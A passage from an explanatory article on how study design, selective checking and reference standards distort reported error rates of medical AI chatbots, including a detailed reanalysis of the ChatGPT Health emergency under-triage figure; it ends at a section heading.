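The hospital has the same difficulty. Two errors in 83 answers are consistent with a true share of errors from about 0.3% to 8%. The chatbot's error rate could therefore be from about 8% to 15%, and the screen could be catching as few as 53% of the errors or as many as 97%. About one time in eight, the random tenth would contain no errors, and the hospital would again report 8%.

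Dividing the work differently would make the estimate slightly more precise. Checking all 170 flagged answers and 83 unflagged ones gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Checking about 100 flagged and 150 unflagged answers takes no more time and reduces the standard error to 1.1 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers. However, 70 flagged answers would then go unread, including about 33 with errors that the doctors could have corrected.

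### Why the sample has to be random

The correction assumes that the decision to check an answer depended only on recorded facts, such as whether the screen flagged it. Suppose the doctors choose 83 unflagged answers that seem odd to them, and eight turn out to be wrong. Weighting these up gives an estimate of 80 hidden errors instead of 20, and an error rate of 16%. If the doctors instead choose short answers because those are quicker to read, they may find no errors and report a rate of 8%.

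If doctors check some kinds of answers more often than others, evaluators can correct for this as long as they have recorded the preference. Suppose the unflagged answers consist of 230 long ones with 16 errors and 600 short ones with four. The doctors check half of the long answers and find eight errors, then check a quarter of the short answers and find one. Applying the overall error rate in the 265 checked answers to all 830 gives an estimate of 28 hidden errors. Estimating the long and short answers separately, by doubling the eight and quadrupling the one, gives the correct total of 20.

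*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for studies in which three screening tests influence who gets the reference standard. An evaluator could use it when a keyword filter, a model grader and a user's complaint can each lead to a review. Another method, multiple imputation, uses everything known about an unchecked case to fill in several plausible results, and repeats the analysis with each. But as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out, an evaluator can't tell from the data whether some unrecorded fact also influenced which cases were checked.

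Evaluators of chatbots can avoid most of this trouble because a doctor can read any of the chatbot's answers without harming the patient. By contrast, a surgeon who uses a scan to look for spreading cancer can biopsy the bright spots, but has no site to biopsy if the scan shows none. If a computer randomly selects which unflagged answers the doctor reads, the assumption holds by design.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

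In the 1990s, researchers were evaluating new DNA tests for chlamydia. The usual reference standard was culture, or growing the organism in a laboratory. Culture misses some infections, so a new test that detected them appeared to give false positives. To correct for this, many researchers ran a further test on the samples where the first two disagreed and used its result as the final answer. Where the first two agreed, they accepted the result without further testing. This is called discrepant analysis.

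The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised discrepant analysis in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996) and *Discrepant analysis: a biased and an unscientific method* (1999). In the later paper, Hadgu disputes a claim that the practice causes little bias in estimates of specificity.

The retest can turn an apparent error into a correct result, but it can't reveal an error in a sample where both methods were wrong. The measured error rate can therefore only fall or stay the same, and even settling each disagreement by coin toss would halve it on average.

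Researchers still use this method. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023), a new test for eight infectious agents disagreed with the reference result on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers retested 52 of these, and 34 of the retests supported the new test. Counting those 34 as correct reduces the disagreement from 17% to about 6%. Some of that reduction is probably justified, since reference results can be wrong. But retesting a random sample of the other 260 specimens would have shown whether the new test and the reference method also made the same mistakes.

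*Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, settled disagreements by taking the majority result of three tests. One of the three was the new test itself, which adds incorporation bias.

Evaluators of language models do something very similar when they re-review only the benchmark answers that were marked wrong. In the earlier example of a faulty answer key, an apparent error rate of 4% on 1,000 questions would mean that they re-review only 40 answers.

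| Model | Key | Questions | Marked as an error | After reviewing only the marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 920 | No | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Yes | Error |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Yes | Correct |
| Wrong, same answer as the key | Wrong | 40 | No | Correct |

The reviewers examine the 40 marked errors, find that the key was wrong on 30 of them, and correct it. The apparent error rate drops to 1%. Every correction was justified, but the apparent rate is further from the true rate of 5% because nobody examined the 40 questions on which the model and the key made the same mistake.

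Checking a random tenth of the 960 answers marked as correct would reveal about four of these shared mistakes. Each represents ten in the full set, so they add about 40 errors to the ten that remained and bring the estimated error rate back to 5%. The audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal included a check of this kind and found no faults in 60 questions, but that result is still consistent with faults in up to about 6% of the questions that every model got "right".

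Selective review can also distort comparisons between models. If a company re-reviews its own model's failures and publishes the new score next to a competitor's old one, errors in the answer key still lower the competitor's score.

### Different standards for different cases

Sometimes evaluators check every output but use different methods for different cases, which is called differential verification. For example, they might compare the answers to easy cases with a guideline and send the hard cases to a panel of doctors. If the guideline allows only one answer while the panel accepts any answer it considers defensible, the easy cases are judged more strictly than the hard ones.

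| Reference standard | Error rate, easy cases | Error rate, hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline for all cases | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Panel for all cases | 4% | 15% | 6.2% |
| Guideline for easy cases, panel for hard ones | 10% | 15% | 11% |

The mixed rate of 11% measures neither how often the model departs from the guideline nor how often doctors would object to its answers. It also makes the hard cases look only slightly harder than the easy ones, although under either standard alone their error rate is nearly four times as high or more.

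The bias is harder to spot when the test result determines which standard is used to check it. In a study of the elbow extension test, the investigators planned X-rays for patients who could not straighten the elbow. Those who could were to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days, and came back for an X-ray only if they met certain criteria. A small fracture that was healing well could therefore count as no fracture. But 181 patients who could straighten the elbow had X-rays anyway, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* used their results to estimate what X-raying everyone would have shown. The corrected negative predictive value was below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely.

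A study of a triage chatbot could easily repeat this design. Patients whom the chatbot sends to the emergency department get blood tests and scans, while those it tells to stay at home get a telephone call a week later. If someone who stayed at home had a minor stroke but feels better by the time of the call, the study would count the chatbot's advice as correct. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

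The usual advice is to report results separately for each reference standard. It also helps to apply both standards to a random sample of the same cases to see how often they disagree. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used several standards in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a study of AI advice at two clinics in Nigeria. Physicians at the clinics saw and treated the same patients as the health workers, and assessed the care plans that the health workers made with and without the AI's help. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions, and academic physicians later reviewed a subset of the notes. Unlike someone reading the notes, the physicians at the clinics could notice a symptom that the health worker had never written down.

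### Errors that users report

Once a system is in use, the cheapest way to count its errors is to wait for people to report them. But an error is counted only if someone notices and reports it. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers with an error rate of 10%, and users notice a fifth of the errors and report a tenth of those, the company will receive 20 reports. The reported error rate would then be 0.2%, and making the report button easier to find could double it.

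Complaints may not even show which systems are worse. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 1,000 popular medical chatbots and found almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.07) between their reviews and four automatic measures of hallucination. The number of reviews, both good and bad, closely followed how much people used the chatbot. The automatic measures are rough, which would weaken any correlation, but the result gives little reason to trust reviews to indicate accuracy.

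Trends in feedback can also mislead. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments on an AI agent built into patient records. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, which the paper describes as consistent with engineers fixing the problems. The engineers may well have fixed them, but these are percentages of comments, not outputs, so the share can fall even when the number of error reports stays the same. For example, 12 error reports would be 80% of 15 comments but 30% of 40. The share would also fall if users got tired of reporting the same fault, or if the most frustrated users stopped using the agent.

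Incident reports may also miss AI errors because hospitals don't recognise them. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, described a survey of 124 hospital quality and safety executives by ECRI, a patient safety organisation. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether any errors had occurred. At a hospital where executives were unsure, an empty incident log would be very weak evidence that the AI made few errors.

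### A random sample at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its AI Consult tool, based on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow is advisory, and the officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits in 2025, after Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinical officers.

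The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study measured the officers' errors rather than the tool's, but the same design would work equally well for a chatbot's answers.

Murray, Yazdany and Chen (2025) instead studied the safety problems that clinicians described in feedback on AI scribes at a large US hospital system. The most significant risks came from transcription errors about medication and treatment.

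| | Korom and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How cases reached the researchers | Random sample of visits | Feedback that clinicians chose to submit |
| Who identified the errors | Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool | Clinicians who used the scribe |
| What the design can estimate | How often errors occur, and whether the tool reduces them | Which kinds of error clinicians notice and report |
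| What it can miss | Errors that don't show in the notes, and rare disasters | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |

The Penda study also suggests that checking only the visits with a red signal would have missed most diagnostic errors. The tool ran silently in the control group, so the researchers could compare its final signal with the physicians' ratings in both groups. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red signal for the diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended yellow and 20.5% of those that ended green. But judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the sample contained roughly 300 red visits, 1,400 yellow and 1,200 green, so the red ones accounted for only about a sixth of the diagnostic errors.

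During the same weeks, staff filed 12 patient safety reports in Penda's own reporting system, while the random review implies a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. The two sources count different things, since the reports concern harm or near misses and many of the diagnostic errors were probably minor. But a manager with only the reports would have seen seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it, and might have concluded that the tool was causing harm.

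The reports were still useful. Two of them concerned deaths, one in each group, and both times the tool had produced red alerts that might have helped. The officer in the control group could not see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the other officer saw them. A random sample of one visit in seven would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing both deaths.

Random sampling also doesn't make the ratings reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a diagnostic error was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.23). Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

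### When clinicians reject the advice

Hospitals can also count how often clinicians edit or ignore an AI's suggestions, but this can miss harmful advice that clinicians accept. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from Penda's clinics, dated July to September 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of AI Consult. The reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice appeared in the final notes. Counting only the harmful advice that clinicians kept out of the notes would have found 48 cases, or 3.3% of records.

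Advice that clinicians reject can also be good. In a randomised trial of the newer version, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. Clinicians had not followed 23.2% of them, but the reviewing physicians considered only 4.2% of the 1,000 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Counting every rejection as an error would have made the error rate more than five times as high.

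The 4.2% also reflects partial verification, because it covers only red alerts. The worst failure for a tool like this is probably a green signal when the patient is in danger, which a review of red alerts can't detect. The trial measured patients' outcomes much more completely. Research assistants telephoned patients in both groups after 3 and 14 days, whatever the tool had advised, and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment.

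Asking clinicians to check the AI's work deliberately is better than counting their edits, but the AI's output may influence their judgment. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician reviewed 277 patients' prescriptions with the system's findings in view. The system appeared to have flagged all 206 patients who had a significant problem, a sensitivity of 100%. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the findings first probably inflated the agreement. The clinician did find additional problems in some of the flagged patients, so they were not simply accepting the system's findings, but a second clinician working without those findings might have found patients the system had missed.

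Even a random sample and independent reviewers may not establish a tool's error rate. Before the larger review of AI Consult's records, Penda's quality team had audited 100 random cases from the early version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the outputs had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been less than one in a thousand, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool or the cases may have changed between the two reviews, or Penda's staff may have had a higher threshold for calling advice harmful. Having both teams rate the same records, without seeing each other's ratings, would show how much of the difference came from the reviewers.

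## Taking one published figure apart: the 52% of emergencies ChatGPT Health under-triaged

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies drew wide media coverage, and critics soon disputed it. The figure is unusually easy to check because the researchers published their prompts, the counts for each emergency scenario and their exchange with the peer reviewers.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from January 9 to 11, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

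### How the researchers tested the chatbot

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. They entered each variant in a new conversation, which produced 960 responses.

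ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home |
| B | See a doctor within a few weeks |
| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours |
| D | Get emergency care now |

The prompt also required a short explanation and a confidence score. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

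Three physicians on the research team independently set the right level for each vignette, using published guidelines, and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes, which the researchers called clear cases, and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest, the edge cases.

### The two scenarios behind the figure

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single right answer. They were two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each had 16 variants, making 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them, or 51.6%.

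A peer reviewer questioned whether so few emergencies could support the study's main claim. On January 27, the researchers tested four more scenarios with textbook symptoms, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in every case.

| Scenario | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
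| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |

The 51.6% is the average of the under-triage rates in two scenarios, 87.5% and 15.6%, and it describes neither well. The chatbot sent patients with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, but Healthcare Brew (2026), a news site, reported that it didn't tell them to go to the hospital.

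The same data give several other under-triage rates, depending on which cases are in the denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | 33 of 64 | How often did the chatbot under-triage the two emergencies in the original set? |
| 17.2% | 33 of 192 | How often did it under-triage all six emergencies, including the textbook ones? |
| 12.2% | 43 of 352 | How often did it under-triage the original clear cases that needed a doctor at all? |
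| 9.0% | 43 of 480 | How often did it under-triage all the original clear cases? |

The 9.0% is the least useful figure for judging safety, because 128 of its 480 responses concerned patients who could stay at home. That is the least urgent advice possible, so the chatbot could not under-triage them. The 17.2% depends on how many textbook emergencies the researchers added. With ten in total, all with the same perfect result, it would have been 8.6%. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may also have changed the chatbot between the two rounds of testing. To estimate the rate among real emergencies, they would have needed to weight the scenarios by how common each kind is.

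The added scenarios also weaken a conclusion the researchers stressed, that ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes of urgency. Its accuracy was 35% on A, 93% on B, 77% on C and 48% on D. Including the textbook emergencies raises the accuracy on D to 83%, higher than on C. The accuracy on A, for patients who could stay at home, is still poor, but it comes from only four scenarios.

### Who decided that these were emergencies

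The asthma patient is 36 years old and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, oxygen is low, carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and the patient can breathe out at only about 60% of their best rate. The researchers regard this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanation sometimes noted the raised carbon dioxide but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

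The symptom-only version leaves out those measurements but keeps D as the only right answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who later ran the same cases on other models, question that label. A physician on their team disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

The 52% figure depends heavily on this label. If C were also acceptable for the symptom-only asthma vignette, that vignette would become an edge case, and the under-triage rate for the remaining clear emergencies would fall to 18 of 48, or 37.5%. If C were acceptable for both asthma vignettes, only ketoacidosis would remain, and the rate would be 15.6%. One physician's dissent is not enough to overrule three physicians and a guideline, especially for the version with abnormal test results, but 28 of the 33 errors depend on how urgent this one asthma attack was.

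The physicians also accepted either C or D for twelve scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, which many readers would call emergencies. Advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C) counted as correct for these patients, and the 51.6% excludes them. If the physicians had required D for some of these scenarios, the denominator would have been larger and the rate could have been quite different.

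### Why 64 responses carry the information of about four

The 64 responses come from two scenarios, and responses to the same scenario tend to be right or wrong together, as with NOHARM's variants. The 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate should therefore be wider than the range of about 40% to 63% that independent responses would give.

Another part of the study shows how strong this tendency can be. The researchers checked whether a suicide helpline banner appeared in response to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, again with 16 variants each. The banner never appeared for ten vignettes, always appeared for two, and appeared inconsistently for the other two. For the 12 vignettes with consistent results, the 15 responses after the first added almost no information.

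Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × within-case correlation

Here *m* is the number of responses per case. The within-case correlation is 1 if responses to the same case are always identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different cases. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would provide the same information.

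For the emergencies, *m* is 32, because each scenario has two versions with 16 variants each. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as four independent ones.

| Within-case correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 40% to 63% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 16 | 29% to 73% |
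| 0.5 | 16.5 | 4 | 16% to 86% |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 10% to 91% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes three-quarters of the information. The results for asthma and ketoacidosis suggest a correlation of about 0.67, though two scenarios are far too few to estimate it well. Even the wider intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the two scenarios were a random sample of emergencies, which they were not.

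One peer reviewer made the same point in the peer review file, writing that because the variations hardly affected the advice, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The researchers agreed that the 960 responses were not 960 independent clinical scenarios.

The researchers allowed for clustering in some of their analyses, and in one it changed the conclusion. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, a highly significant difference when all the responses were treated as independent. When the researchers compared responses to the same vignette, the relationship between confidence and correctness was no longer significant. Stated confidence seems to have been higher for easier vignettes, which doesn't help a user tell whether a particular answer is right.

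The variants were much better suited to their original purpose of testing whether irrelevant details change the advice, because each vignette serves as its own control. Among the edge cases, the advice differed from the baseline in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative played down the symptoms and 3.3% when no one did. About half of all shifts in the edge cases were towards less urgent care. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but their data could not rule out a substantial one.

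Testing more scenarios is the best way to narrow the interval, but clustering still matters. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* used 28 emergency vignettes, each given to 15 chatbots. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 8%. The published interval, which allows for repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots, is about three times as wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%.

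### What happened when the format changed

Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney ran two experiments to measure how much the forced letter and the rest of the prompt affected the result. The experiments support different conclusions.

In the first, they tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. The largest differences were in the asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When required to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended emergency care in 0%, 16% and 24% of runs, respectively. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

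An earlier version of their paper, based on this experiment alone, had a title that overstated the result by attributing triage failure to the test's format and not to the models' ability. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the symptom-only asthma case from the original study, it chose the emergency department for all 16 variants, even though it had to pick a letter. Its failures therefore depended on how the asthma case was written as well as on the answer format.

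In the second experiment, the researchers tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the changes in race, gender and other details. They rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the content or the apparent urgency, so the researchers replaced those. They then varied the wording and the answer format separately.

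| Wording of the case | Answer format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt with forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did slightly worse in free text. They under-triaged the emergencies 50% of the time when they answered the patient-style messages freely and 21% of the time when they answered the same messages with a letter. Most of this effect is not visible in the overall accuracy figures, because only four of the 60 vignettes are clear emergencies. The emergency rates are also uncertain because they rest on so few vignettes. With the original prompt, for example, all eight errors came from the symptom-only asthma vignette.

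### Turning a paragraph into one of four letters

Much of the 50% probably comes from how the models' answers were converted to letters. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. None of the four letters means "today". Two AI judges converted each answer to a letter and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditional advice. They often chose C, which counts as under-triage. Every free-text answer they scored as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes received a C.

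The judges sometimes disagreed about the same answer. When the models answered the original wording in free text, one judge classified 11 of the 24 emergency answers as under-triage and the other classified 6, so the under-triage rate was either 46% or 25%, depending on the judge.

Better graders would solve only part of this grading problem. Sixty per cent of the free-text answers across all 60 vignettes made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. To evaluate such answers properly, researchers would need to supply the patient's reply and score what the model recommends next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing these replies in advance, and call this the most important missing experiment in the literature.

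The comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference came from scoring, because the models wrote new answers in each format and their advice may have changed too. For example, a model that would suggest a same-day clinic in its own words might choose the emergency department if the only other option were care in 24–48 hours.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) in the version that the replication used. This is the closest match to the six models' 16.7%, but it comes from only four responses. For the symptom-only asthma vignette, that version happened to be the only one of the 16 that ChatGPT Health triaged correctly.

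The replication contains some evidence that the original study found a real weakness. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient with abnormal test results in 13 of 16 variants, including the one used in the replication. Given that same prompt, the other six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. Having to answer with a letter therefore can't be the only reason ChatGPT Health failed. The study's log lists the model behind it as GPT-5 mini, which may have handled the case less well because it is a smaller model.

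### The researchers' defence

In the peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues defend their design as a stress test, a term one reviewer had recommended. Another reviewer had objected that most people with a true emergency would call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people will use ChatGPT Health in an emergency because it is available at all hours and does not turn away urgent questions, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals. Their reply gives a good reason to test emergencies, even if they are rare among the chatbot's users. But a stress test, like other sets of hard cases, can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

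They also defend the standardised prompt. Real patients differ in how much they write and how well they describe their symptoms, which could obscure the effects of race, gender or a dismissive friend, so the researchers kept everything else constant to isolate those effects. Using a single prompt also meant they could not try several and publish the most alarming result. But they did not test any other wording or let the chatbot answer freely, as a reviewer had suggested. They acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation.

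The researchers argue that 51.6% is probably a lower bound, because their vignettes were complete and well organised and the chatbot is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that patients write. The Oxford study by Bean and colleagues gives this some support, since people who used chatbots chose the right level of care less often than the models did alone.

The study's own results give it less support. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies 56% of the time when it had test results and 47% of the time when it had only symptoms. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that more complete information made the chatbot safer. A real conversation also lets the chatbot ask for missing facts, which the study's prompt did not allow. In one reply to reviewers, the researchers wrote more cautiously that even the direction of the difference would need direct testing.

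A larger problem is that real emergencies include strokes and severe allergic reactions, which ChatGPT Health triaged correctly every time. Even if patients' own descriptions made it do worse on asthma and ketoacidosis, its under-triage rate across all emergencies could be far below 51.6%. The figure could be a lower bound only for patients like those in the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios.

The reviewer who had questioned the number of emergencies raised the issue again in the second round, noting that the chatbot looked better across all six scenarios than in the original two. The researchers agreed that asthma accounted for most of the failures and added a sentence saying nobody had tested whether the problem extended to other acute conditions. They also narrowed the title, which had referred to "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" in general. The 51.6% figure stayed in the paper,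 and Mount Sinai said in its press release that the tool had under-triaged "more than half of cases" that physicians considered emergencies. It also said that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well, but did not mention that the failures came from two scenarios.

### Later replies and newer models

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson argued that the company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This objection is mainly about whether the study's results apply to real use. It doesn't show that the chatbot's advice in the asthma scenario was right, and neither article cites an under-triage rate from real conversations.

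The number of people at risk is also unclear. Mount Sinai's press release says about 40 million people were using the tool every day, but OpenAI's spokesperson said only a limited number of users had access to ChatGPT Health. The 40 million figure probably refers to everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

In June, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians compared its answers with those of older models and other physicians, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to refer the patient. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses flagged for possible factual errors had fallen by 71% in two months. The announcement gives no under-triage rate and no results for the Mount Sinai cases. Fewer factual errors wouldn't necessarily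 fix the asthma problem, because the chatbot had described some of the patient's warning signs correctly and still given the wrong advice.

Other models have done better on emergencies in similar tests. The six models in the Macquarie replication under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt, and the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study did so in 5.5%, even though they also had to choose one of four levels. But the psychiatric cases were different, and 763 of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the case required. A low under-triage rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to send too many people to hospital.

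### What the study establishes

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a potentially dangerous failure in a product already in use. It occurred in most variants of the asthma scenario, including those with abnormal test results, where six other models made no such mistake. OpenAI had good reason to investigate how ChatGPT Health responds to worsening asthma. The study does not establish how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies in general, because nearly all of the failures came from one scenario.

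In tests in January 2026, ChatGPT Health had to answer a single message with one of four letters. It advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 28 of 32 responses to one asthma scenario and 5 of 32 responses to one ketoacidosis scenario. It gave that advice in none of its 128 responses to four textbook emergencies.

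## Which design choices move the reported rate most

The ChatGPT Health figure depended heavily on two scenarios and one disputed label, but a single study can't show which design choices usually matter most. Researchers have investigated this for diagnostic tests by comparing many studies of the same test. If results are consistently better in studies of hand-picked patients than in studies that include everyone who arrives, the choice of patients probably explains part of the difference.

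### Design flaws in studies of diagnostic tests

Such comparisons need a single measure of how well a test performs, usually the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. A test that can't distinguish the two groups has a ratio of 1. In the elbow example, 80 patients with a fracture tested positive and 20 tested negative, so the odds are 4. Among patients without a fracture, 90 tested positive and 810 tested negative, so the odds are 1/9. Dividing 4 by 1/9 gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 36.

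Researchers then compare studies that have a certain design feature with studies of the same test that lack it:

relative diagnostic odds ratio = diagnostic odds ratio with the feature / diagnostic odds ratio without it

A value above 1 means that studies with the feature report better performance.

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies. Studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group had a relative ratio of 3.0, and those that used different reference tests for positive and negative results had a relative ratio of 2.2. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) then examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They left out every meta-analysis Lijmer and colleagues had used, so that their results would be an independent check.

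Converting these ratios to error rates requires an assumption, because many combinations of sensitivity and specificity give the same diagnostic odds ratio. If the two are equal, the error rate is the same at any prevalence:

error rate = 1 / (1 + √diagnostic odds ratio)

The median diagnostic odds ratio in the 31 meta-analyses was 30, which corresponds to an error rate of 15.4%. The last column of the table shows the error rate that a study of a test with this odds ratio would report if the study had the feature in that row.

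| Design feature | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 1 | 15.4% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 7.6% |
| Data collected retrospectively | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 12.6% |
| Differential verification | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) | 12.6% |
| Non-consecutive patients | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 13.0% |
| Incorporation of the test result in the reference standard | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8) | 13.4% |
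| Partial verification | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) | 14.8% |
| Patients selected because a doctor had referred them for the test | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 20.5% |

The largest effect is the least certain. Only five studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, and they covered just two tests. The design greatly inflated the results of a laboratory test for bacterial infection but had a much smaller effect on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The confidence interval is consistent with a reported error rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Lijmer and colleagues reported a narrower interval for separate control groups (2.0 to 4.5), partly because their method assumed that a flaw affects every test equally.

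Studies that took a random sample of eligible patients had a relative ratio of 1.7, slightly higher than the ratio for non-consecutive patients, even though random sampling is normally good practice. Chance is a likely explanation, because only 17 studies took random samples and the interval includes 1.

Referral had the opposite effect to most of the flaws. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat the most obvious cases without testing and never refer the least likely ones, so the patients who do get tested are the difficult ones in between.

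These ratios are averages, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a particular result. For differential verification, the variance between meta-analyses was about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, so even if the average of 1.6 were exactly right, the effect for most individual tests could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.8. Choosing patients non-consecutively can also bias results in either direction, since investigators may leave out complicated patients or obvious ones.

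The average effects are also small compared with the range of error rates for language models. A design flaw would need a relative ratio of 361 to lower the reported error rate from 50% to 5%. The statistical model multiplies the effects of flaws that occur together, but having both retrospective data and non-consecutive patients would lower a study's reported error rate only from 15.4% to about 10.5%. Other factors, such as differences in what counts as an error and in the models themselves, must contribute to the much wider range for language models.

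### Why partial verification seemed harmless

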